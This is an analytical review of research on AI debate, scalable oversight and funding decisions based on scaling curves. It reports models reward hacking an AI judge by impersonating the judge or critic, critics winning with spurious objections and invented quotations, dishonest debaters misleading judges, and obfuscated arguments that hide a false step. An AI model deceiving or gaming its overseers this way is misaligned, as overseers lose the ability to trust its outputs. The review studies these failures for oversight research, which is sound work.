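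Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend an assigned answer. When the consultant could choose its answer, judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate on the hidden-text tasks, and about equally accurate on the rest. Debate still did better when the stronger model chose the wrong answer, because judges noticed the mistake much more often when an opponent argued against it. An overseer who mainly fears being misled by a mistaken or dishonest model could therefore reasonably choose debate despite its lower average accuracy.

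### A critic that is better than the judge

The 2024 results did not explain why debate sometimes helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues proposed an answer after testing five pairs of models on competitive programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. One copy of a model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy acted as a critic who could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic, but the proposer still defended its own answer, so consultancy was not handicapped by making a model argue for an answer it had been assigned.

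They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
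| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge mostly stopped checking when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one.

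Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because a judge that approves a wrong answer rewards the model for it. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on code, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the result. However, later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and a single critique did as well as a full debate.

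If this explanation is right, it gives some reason to expect a rising trend, because an improving model will eventually be a better critic than a judge whose ability stays fixed. But whether the judge checks the critic's claims depends on the judge, and a stronger debater might well make checking harder. The experiment can't settle this because no judge was paired with more than one debater. With only five pairs, the researchers also call their condition a hypothesis. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added a mathematics task and described the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

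### Early attempts to train debaters

Debate is a proposed training method in which a model earns rewards by convincing a judge. Training debaters therefore tests the original trend more directly than selecting their best arguments does.

It is unclear how well the first attempt worked. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to train a version of Claude 2 on debates about the same kind of hidden stories. The 2024 DeepMind paper described the results as promising, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that the training had not significantly increased the judge's accuracy.

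Arnesen and colleagues did find an increase. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate transcripts of earlier debates. The model then debated copies of itself, producing two versions of each speech, and was trained to favor the version that left the judge more confident in the side it was arguing. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts and then kept fixed.

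After this training, the model beat its earlier self in 82.5% of debates, a lead of about 270 Elo points. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points. The increase was far too consistent to be chance, but it was only about 1.5 percentage points for every 100 Elo points.

The consultancy results also help explain why Khan and colleagues' judge became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. The retrained judge sided with even the most persuasive consultant only about half the time, and its accuracy stayed flat as consultants improved, so the earlier decline depended at least partly on their judge's gullibility.

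Arnesen and colleagues also measured how much of debate's advantage came from the debaters answering each other:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first and last rows came from hearing both sides, even when neither side had seen the other's argument. One-turn debates, which allowed no rebuttal, helped the judge as much as two-turn debates. Training did increase the debaters' use of evidence, nearly doubling the number of quoted words in their speeches. The trend therefore persisted after training, in a setting where the judge still depended on quotations from a story it couldn't read.

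### Training on maths with nothing hidden

The most demanding test so far came in August 2026, when Google DeepMind trained debaters with full reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that the judge could also read. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

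In the debate version, the model wrote a solution and then, in a separate role, a short critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes that judged the answer correct, and the critic's was $1-r$. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

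The baseline learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as at the start, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
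|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The paper reports that the two-point gain recovers 45% of the gap. This version of PGR measures the gap from the baseline instead of the weak supervisor. The gap is only 4.7 points, so a one-point error in the debate score would change PGR by about 21 percentage points. The ceiling also comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues rightly put more weight on the lasting accuracy. Without correct answers to check against, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is worth more than one that briefly reaches a slightly higher peak.

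Part of the difference may come from slower training, though. For stability, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly may also learn to cheat more slowly. That seems unlikely to explain everything, because the solver still took shortcuts but did not develop the baseline's impersonation tricks.

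The result also depended on a word limit. When critics could write as much as they liked, they soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left critics little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. They describe a concurrent experiment with an open Qwen model in which debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

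Instructions to be honest did not change what the critic learned. The researchers told one critic to confirm correct solutions and another to present the strongest case against every solution, but after training both picked at small ambiguities and rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the solver reply helped in this case, which is one of the few signs in these studies that an extra round is useful.

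The debaters became much better at the task during training, so this experiment is also a kind of scaling curve. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge became more reliable as the debaters improved. Here the judge's reliability held steady with a critic and fell without one. Steady reliability may be good enough for oversight, but it differs from the original trend, and it came with a constraint that researchers had to find by trial and error.

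### People who start with the wrong belief

All the judges so far in this section were language models, but debate is meant to help people, who bring existing opinions to it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims about the disease. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, or a single copy argued for an assigned verdict. Each judge gave an answer before and after the arguments.

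| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups of judges. Its final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views but 4.7 among sceptics. The paper gives two p-values for the smaller lead, 0.2 in the text and less than 0.01 in a caption. The 0.2 is the credible one, because a difference of that size over 437 sessions could easily arise by chance. Consultancy did most of its harm by persuading judges with mainstream views to abandon correct answers, which happened in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions and 8.6% of their debate sessions.

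Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, and those given the background and beliefs of particular people were more accurate than the human judges, at 78.5%. The study tested climate claims only with AI judges, so its results for human judges cover only COVID-19 claims.

A 2026 study by Carro and colleagues suggests that results with AI judges may poorly predict results with human judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten obscure scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges lacked expertise in the topics, but no information was withheld from them. By design, about half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

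Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and barely changed after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but judging from the percentages, there were only 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With so few, 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing, and the final difference between the two methods could be due to chance. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which is more convincing but still modest.

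The AI judges started from much higher accuracy, so debate could raise it less and lower it more. When the researchers gave them no artificial beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.068), and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. A developer who tested debate on only one of these judges could conclude that it helps or that it harms, depending on the judge.

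Both studies show that debate can help people on questions without a hidden story to quote from. But each study used debaters of a single strength, so they did not test whether debate would help more with stronger debaters.

### Truth and what the debater believes

In most debate experiments, "lying" has meant defending the answer the dataset marks as wrong, whatever the debater believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated arguing against one's own belief from defending a wrong answer by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against their own views.

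In the study, models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when another model compared their arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the debaters' beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. When models chose which side to argue, they tended to pick the judge's if told that the judge disagreed with them.

This suggests another explanation for the rising curve. A stronger model is more often right about what a story says, so it more often believes the correct answer when assigned to argue for it. If arguments are persuasive because the model believes them, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer would grow with the model's ability, as Khan and colleagues found. The advantage would then shrink or reverse on questions where the model believes a wrong answer, and both copies in a debate would share that belief. Nobody has tested this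 directly, and results on moral questions may not carry over to factual ones. But the possibility is a reason to plot a separate debate curve for questions that the debaters themselves get wrong.

### When a little checking makes things worse

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program checked every quotation. A real overseer would probably have time to check only a few claims and would have to choose which. A small experiment in 2026 simulated this with three invented worlds, each described in about a page of text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about these worlds three times. The judge could send a limited number of factual claims to another model, which compared them with the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

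| Claims the judge could check | Dishonest debater's wins, small judge (8B) | Dishonest debater's wins, large judge (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 26.1% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| 20 | Not tested | 0.0% |

Limited checking appears to have made both judges worse, though the evidence for the small judge is suggestive at best. Each of its figures comes from 318 verdicts, and a simple significance test gives p-values of about 0.4 for one check, 0.02 for two and 0.2 for five. None of these is significant after correcting for three comparisons. The verdicts are also not fully independent, because each question appears three times.

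The result for the large judge is more reliable. Its losses rose from 6 in 318 to 28 with one check, which would be very unlikely by chance on the same test. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, and a judge that lost 5% of the time would still get a perfect score on that many about one time in seven.

The reasons for the mistakes matter more than the exact rates. When checking turned the large judge's correct verdict into a wrong one, the judge had most often asked about a true statement, and the checking model had answered "no" because the wording included a detail missing from the description. That is mostly a flaw in the checking model, which a better design might fix. When checking misled the small judge, it had usually confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and the judge then trusted that debater on the main question. People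 make this mistake too, and a skilled liar could encourage it by filling an argument with true statements. More checking therefore doesn't always help, and a funder should ask who picks the claims to check and what the judge concludes from the answers.

### Oversight as the capability gap grows

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) addresses how far ahead of its overseer a model can get before oversight fails, which none of these experiments measures. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger model trying to get past it. Each player has a score specific to that game, and the gap between the two scores determines the chance that oversight succeeds, as with Elo ratings.

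A player's score in the game rises roughly linearly with its general ability, except that very weak models all do equally badly and very strong ones all do equally well. If game scores rose exactly as fast as general ability, an overseer 400 points behind would succeed one time in 11. It would succeed more often if game scores rose more slowly than general ability.

The researchers fitted these lines for four games and then estimated the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were:

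| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Detecting backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate succeeds much more often than the other games, but it still fails in about half of the attempts. Elasky and colleagues, summarising this work, note that success rates for all the games decline as the overseen system grows stronger. This doesn't contradict the original curve, because the two results have different horizontal axes. Khan and colleagues always matched a debater with its own copy, so the honest side was never weaker than the dishonest side, whereas Engels, Baek and colleagues made the overseer the weaker player. A technique can improve along the first axis and get worse along the second, so someone deciding whether to rely on it for superhuman models needs to know about both.

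### Obfuscated arguments

In theory, the trend could also reverse even between equal debaters. In a long debate, the debaters break a complicated claim into simpler ones until they reach something the judge can check. This works if the honest debater can find the faulty step in a false argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes, who had studied debates between people, described arguments in which neither side can find that step, which she called the obfuscated arguments problem.

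If a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 plausible steps, one of them false, and the honest debater has time to examine 10, the honest debater has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. With 1,000 steps, the chance is 1%. Making the argument longer may take the dishonest debater very little effort, but it leaves the honest debater almost no chance of finding the error. The honest debater could say that some step must be wrong without knowing which, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge learns nothing from the claim.

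Stronger models could make this worse, because they can write longer and more plausible arguments. The curve might then rise while debates are short and fall once debaters learn to obfuscate. The existing experiments were unlikely to detect this, because Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words a turn and Carro and colleagues allowed 100, too few for an argument with hundreds of steps.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to identify a false one. The prover then has to say whether an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims.

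If an argument has 100 independent steps and an estimator gives each a 98% chance of being correct, the whole argument has only about a 13% chance by those estimates. A dishonest prover that can't locate the error it has hidden can't easily challenge this, because it doesn't know which estimates are wrong. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

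The main assumption is stability: small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. A long argument in which every step has to hold is far from stable. Raising each estimate in the example from 98% to 99% raises the chance that the whole argument holds from 13% to 37%, and raising it to 99.9% gives 90%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that still holds if the estimates are slightly wrong, such as one with several independent lines of support. It is not known whether most important true claims have such arguments.

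In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete version of the method with trained language models, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They designed the rewards to follow the theory closely, but still report misaligned incentives. This suggests that the proof alone is a weak reason to expect debate to keep working as models improve, though one implementation can't refute the proof itself.

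### Where the rising trend has held

Only some of these studies varied the strength of the debaters, and they are the ones that bear directly on the original curve:

| Study | Hidden text | How debaters became stronger | The judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Better models and selection | Rose |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Better models and selection | Rose modestly |
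| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | No | Better models and selection | Little or no trend |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Training | Rose by four points |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | No | Training, with word limits on the critic | Held steady |

Researchers have reproduced the rising trend on several reading tasks, with different models and with training as well as selection. In every case, the judge was a capable AI that could not read the text containing the answer. When the judge had all the information, stronger debaters at best left it about as reliable as before. The trend also has not been convincingly tested with human judges, because among these studies only Khan and colleagues' small trial varied the strength of the debaters that people judged.

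## Deciding how much to invest on the strength of a curve

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each put money or staff into these techniques and published some of their reasons. Scaling curves influenced those decisions less than the timing suggests.

### What the organisations did and why

Anthropic's interpretability team made scaling sparse autoencoders a major priority about eight months before it published its scaling curves, when it had just shown that the method worked on a tiny one-layer model. According to Templeton and colleagues, a major concern was that the method might not be feasible on the best models and so couldn't help with safety in practice. The team invested in scaling the method to find out, which was a good reason to fund an experiment even without a trend. The curves came out of that work and helped the team decide how to spend its computing budget.

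OpenAI announced its $10 million grants programme on the same day as its weak-to-strong results, and Burns and colleagues wrote that they were especially excited to support related research. However, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the page that sets out the terms, gives reasons for the funding other than the curves. It argues that superintelligence could arrive within ten years, that current training methods may not be enough to control it, and that the field has "lots of low-hanging fruit". The programme, a partnership with Eric Schmidt, offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. Weak-to-strong training was one of several topics it listed, along with interpretability and using AI to help people evaluate AI. OpenAI was funding a young field, and the weak-to-strong experiments gave newcomers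 an inexpensive way to start.

DeepMind's decision is the best documented. In 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising fundamental research on autoencoders for the time being. They based this on their own disappointing results with harmful prompts, other groups' negative results in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the shortage of clear successes. They thought the best justification for the field's large investment had been the hope that autoencoders would transform interpretability as a whole. As that hope faded, they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested". They still considered autoencoders useful for some purposes and said they might return if someone made significant progress on the core problems. The team changed its mind because of practical comparisons, although the reconstruction curves had not got any worse.

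Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has also shifted over the past year from fully decomposing models into interpretable parts to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team shifted partly because it increasingly needs to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour and is concerned that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Those are new demands on the team, so the shift is weak evidence about whether autoencoders work. As recently as June, a piece in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool.

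### How far a clean curve should move a decision

A clean curve is evidence for a technique only to the extent that useful techniques produce clean curves more often than useless ones do. Here, a technique is "useful" if it beats the best simpler alternative at its intended job.

Suppose a funder considers 100 techniques, each with a 20% chance of being useful. In this invented example, clean curves appear for 90% of the useful techniques and 60% of the useless ones. That gives 18 useful techniques and 48 useless ones with clean curves, so a clean curve raises a technique's chance of being useful from 20% to 27% (18 in 66).

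Now suppose the funder runs a practical test instead, which 70% of useful techniques pass and 15% of useless ones. Fourteen useful techniques pass and so do 12 useless ones, so a pass raises the chance to 14 in 26, or 54%. The general rule, for any piece of evidence $E$, is

$$\frac{P(\text{useful}\mid E)}{P(\text{useless}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{useful})}{P(\text{useless})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{useful})}{P(E\mid \text{useless})}$$

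The last fraction is 1.5 for the curve and about 4.7 for the practical test. The same invented numbers give these results:

| Evidence | Chance that the technique is useful |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Clean curve | 27% |
| No clean curve | 6% |
| Passes the practical test | 54% |
| Fails the practical test | 8% |
| Clean curve, then passes | 64% |
| Clean curve, then fails | 12% |

The last two rows assume that useful techniques are equally likely to pass the test with or without a clean curve, and that the same is true of useless ones. In this example, the lack of a clean curve is much stronger evidence against a technique than a clean curve is for it. Scaling curves might therefore help a funder more in dropping techniques than in choosing one.

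The most contestable number is the 60% of useless techniques assumed to produce clean curves. If it were only 20%, a clean curve would raise the chance that a technique is useful to 53%, about as much as the practical test does. But two findings suggest the true figure is high. Gao and colleagues got a power law even from autoencoders trained on random noise, though with a much shallower slope. Lourie and colleagues found that performance on most of the tasks they re-examined did not follow language-model loss, even though the loss fell smoothly.

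The figure also depends on how many settings the researchers tried. Suppose useful techniques give a clean curve in 60% of settings and useless ones in 30%. A clean curve in one setting, chosen in advance, raises the chance that a technique is useful from 20% to 33%. If the researchers try three independent settings and show the funder only the best, 94% of useful techniques and 66% of useless ones will produce at least one clean curve, and the chance rises only to 26%. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting all three of their main settings. Khan and colleagues disclosed that they had tried debate on other datasets first, so readers can adjust for this.

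The numbers for the practical test are open to dispute too. The 15% assumes a strong baseline. If the researchers compare the technique with a weak one, half of the useless techniques might pass, and passing would then raise the chance only to 26%, slightly less than the curve did. The 70% assumes a task on which a useful technique can show its advantage, which was doubtful in DeepMind's experiment because the linear probe was almost perfect. People will also disagree about the initial 20%. A clean curve should move someone who starts at 5% to about 7%, and someone who starts at 50% to 60%.

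### Paying for a test before a programme

Suppose a research programme costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million if the technique is useful and nothing if it isn't. The programme breaks even at a 33% chance of success. At 27%, its expected loss is about $1.9 million, so the funder should decline.

But the funder could pay for the practical test first and start the programme only if the technique passes. After a clean curve, the technique has a 30% chance of passing. If it does, it has a 64% chance of being useful, and the programme is worth about $9.1 million more than it costs. Thirty per cent of that is $2.7 million, which is the most the funder should pay for the test. Without the curve, the same calculation gives $1.6 million.

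In this example, the curve is too weak to justify the programme, but it raises the value of the test by more than a million dollars. This result depends on the invented costs and benefits. With a large enough benefit, the programme would be worth funding at 20% even without the curve, and the test would matter less.

### Who pays for movement along the horizontal axis

Even if a technique is useful, more money may not improve it. For sparse autoencoders, the curve plots error against compute, which a funder can buy, so the funder can estimate what a further reduction in error would cost. Under OpenAI's fitted law, doubling the compute removes about 6% of the error that more compute can reduce. Starting from a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, that would lower the normalised error from 0.237 to 0.229. Anyone proposing a larger sparse autoencoder should be able to name something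 people could do at 0.229 that they can't do at 0.237.

Stronger models will arrive whether or not a safety funder pays for them. If weak-to-strong training works better on larger models, the funder gets much of that improvement for free, provided that someone has the method ready when those models arrive. A flat or falling curve can be a better reason to spend, because waiting for larger models won't solve the problem. By this reasoning, the method's disappointing results on reward modelling were a stronger argument for new research than its rising curve on language tasks, as long as the problem looked solvable.

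Debate is mostly in the same position, though a safety budget can also pay for debate training or experiments with human judges. The experiments don't move debate along its curve, but they address the largest gap in the evidence.

When a curve plots a technique's score against model strength, a simpler alternative may also improve as models get stronger. Suppose the technique scores 70% on today's models, 80% on the next generation and 88% on the one after, while the alternative scores 60%, 75% and 87%. The technique has a clean rising curve, but its advantage has shrunk from ten points to one. A funder should ask for a plot of the advantage.

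### Safety scores that rise with general capability

Many published safety scores improve simply because models get better at everything. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They combined 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

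| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 77.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

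The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks are hard to tell apart from ordinary tests of ability. About half of the study's safety benchmarks had high correlations of this kind. Ren and colleagues call presenting general progress as safety progress "safetywashing", and they list the wish to appeal to grantmakers as one of its causes.

The questions used for the original debate curve came from QuALITY. The 88.8% score is for models answering those questions themselves, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from debate. But a funder should expect QuALITY scores to rise with almost any method that lets a judge benefit from a better reader.

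The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two techniques on the same model, but across different models it mostly measures which one knows more. Comparing techniques only on the same model would prevent this confusion, but Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to that rule once a benchmark becomes popular.

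On this basis, a companion essay, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, advises funders to pay for work on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. A commenter objected that more capable models also tend to be newer and have probably had more safety work, so the correlation might partly reflect that work. Choosing the right models could also lower a benchmark's correlation. One author agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't establish a cause, but defended them as a starting point for finding which problems will persist.

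A more serious weakness of the advice, which the essay mentions in a footnote, is that a high correlation may mean either that better models will solve the problem or that the benchmark fails to capture it. A funder can safely move on only in the first case. As an example of the second, TruthfulQA scores could keep improving while models became more willing to lie when lying was advantageous. The correlation doesn't show which case applies, so it gives a funder good reason to distrust the score but little reason to abandon the problem.

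Later studies broadly support the warning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks of the same safety concept, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlations were negative. Refusing harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals were clearly separate from capability, and models that did well on one of these two measures tended to do badly on the other. A technique can therefore improve a model's refusal score just by making the model more cautious, so a funder should ask for both scores.

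Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.690 on its main metric, which is higher than five of the 21 models scored. They also found that safety scores on two benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, so a safety curve with seven or fewer points, as many have, could show a trend by chance.

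### What curves are worth paying for

Despite these problems, the case for spending money on scaling curves is reasonable. They help a team divide its compute and tell whether a change was an improvement. A numerical score also lets the team hand work to AI agents. Wen and colleagues argue that time spent on well-specified problems takes people away from vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgement. If agents can search for better weak-to-strong methods for about $18,000, people can spend more time deciding what to measure.

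Investment in scaling also made the later negative results possible. DeepMind could test autoencoders on harmful prompts because it had already trained a large collection of them for its Gemma models. If nobody had scaled the method beyond a one-layer model, supporters could have blamed any failure on the small scale. Many people had hoped for better results, but the money spent on larger dictionaries made the results much easier to interpret.

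The case against investing on the strength of a curve is that people paid to raise a score will work on raising it. Smith and colleagues want future research to spend much less effort on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and more on finding out what limits autoencoders on practical tasks. Ren and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks in general, which influence where research effort and funding go. Automation could make this worse. When agents can raise a metric with little effort, and sometimes by cheating, a larger number of useless techniques will have impressive results, and the 60% in the earlier example will gradually rise. A clean curve published in 2026 may therefore deserve less weight than one from 2023.

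On balance, a clean scaling curve seems to justify funding a technique until it can be tested in practice. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into written descriptions, show how curves and practical tests can be combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them to reconstruct activations, much as other researchers train sparse autoencoders. But they also checked whether the descriptions became more informative during training, and whether AI agents with the tool were better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

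### A procedure for releasing money

Suppose a team asks for money to train much larger sparse autoencoders and supports the request with a clean reconstruction curve. A funder could proceed as follows:

1. **Name the job without mentioning the technique.** Here it might be to find out why a model misbehaves when nobody has a hypothesis. Known problems with plenty of labelled examples would be the wrong job, because a linear probe already handles them well.
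2. **Choose the baseline.** The model's own neurons are a natural one, since Shone and Dunlap found that they help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Auditors should have the same amount of time with either tool, and someone who wants the baseline to win should set it up.
3. **List the conditions to vary.** These should include the dictionary's size, the size of the model under study, and kinds of misbehaviour that the team did not use while developing its method. The plot to ask for is the autoencoder's lead over the baseline under each condition.
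4. **Write down the result that would stop funding, before anyone runs the test.** For instance, the funder might stop unless autoencoders raise the share of successful audits from 50% to about 70%. Detecting a difference that large with 80% reliability takes roughly 93 audits per tool, so a trial with 20 would probably settle nothing.
5. **Release the money in steps.** The first payment covers the comparison with dictionaries that already exist. The funder pays for a larger dictionary only if the lead over the baseline has grown with dictionary size, and for a full programme only after a separate team has repeated the result on a new model.
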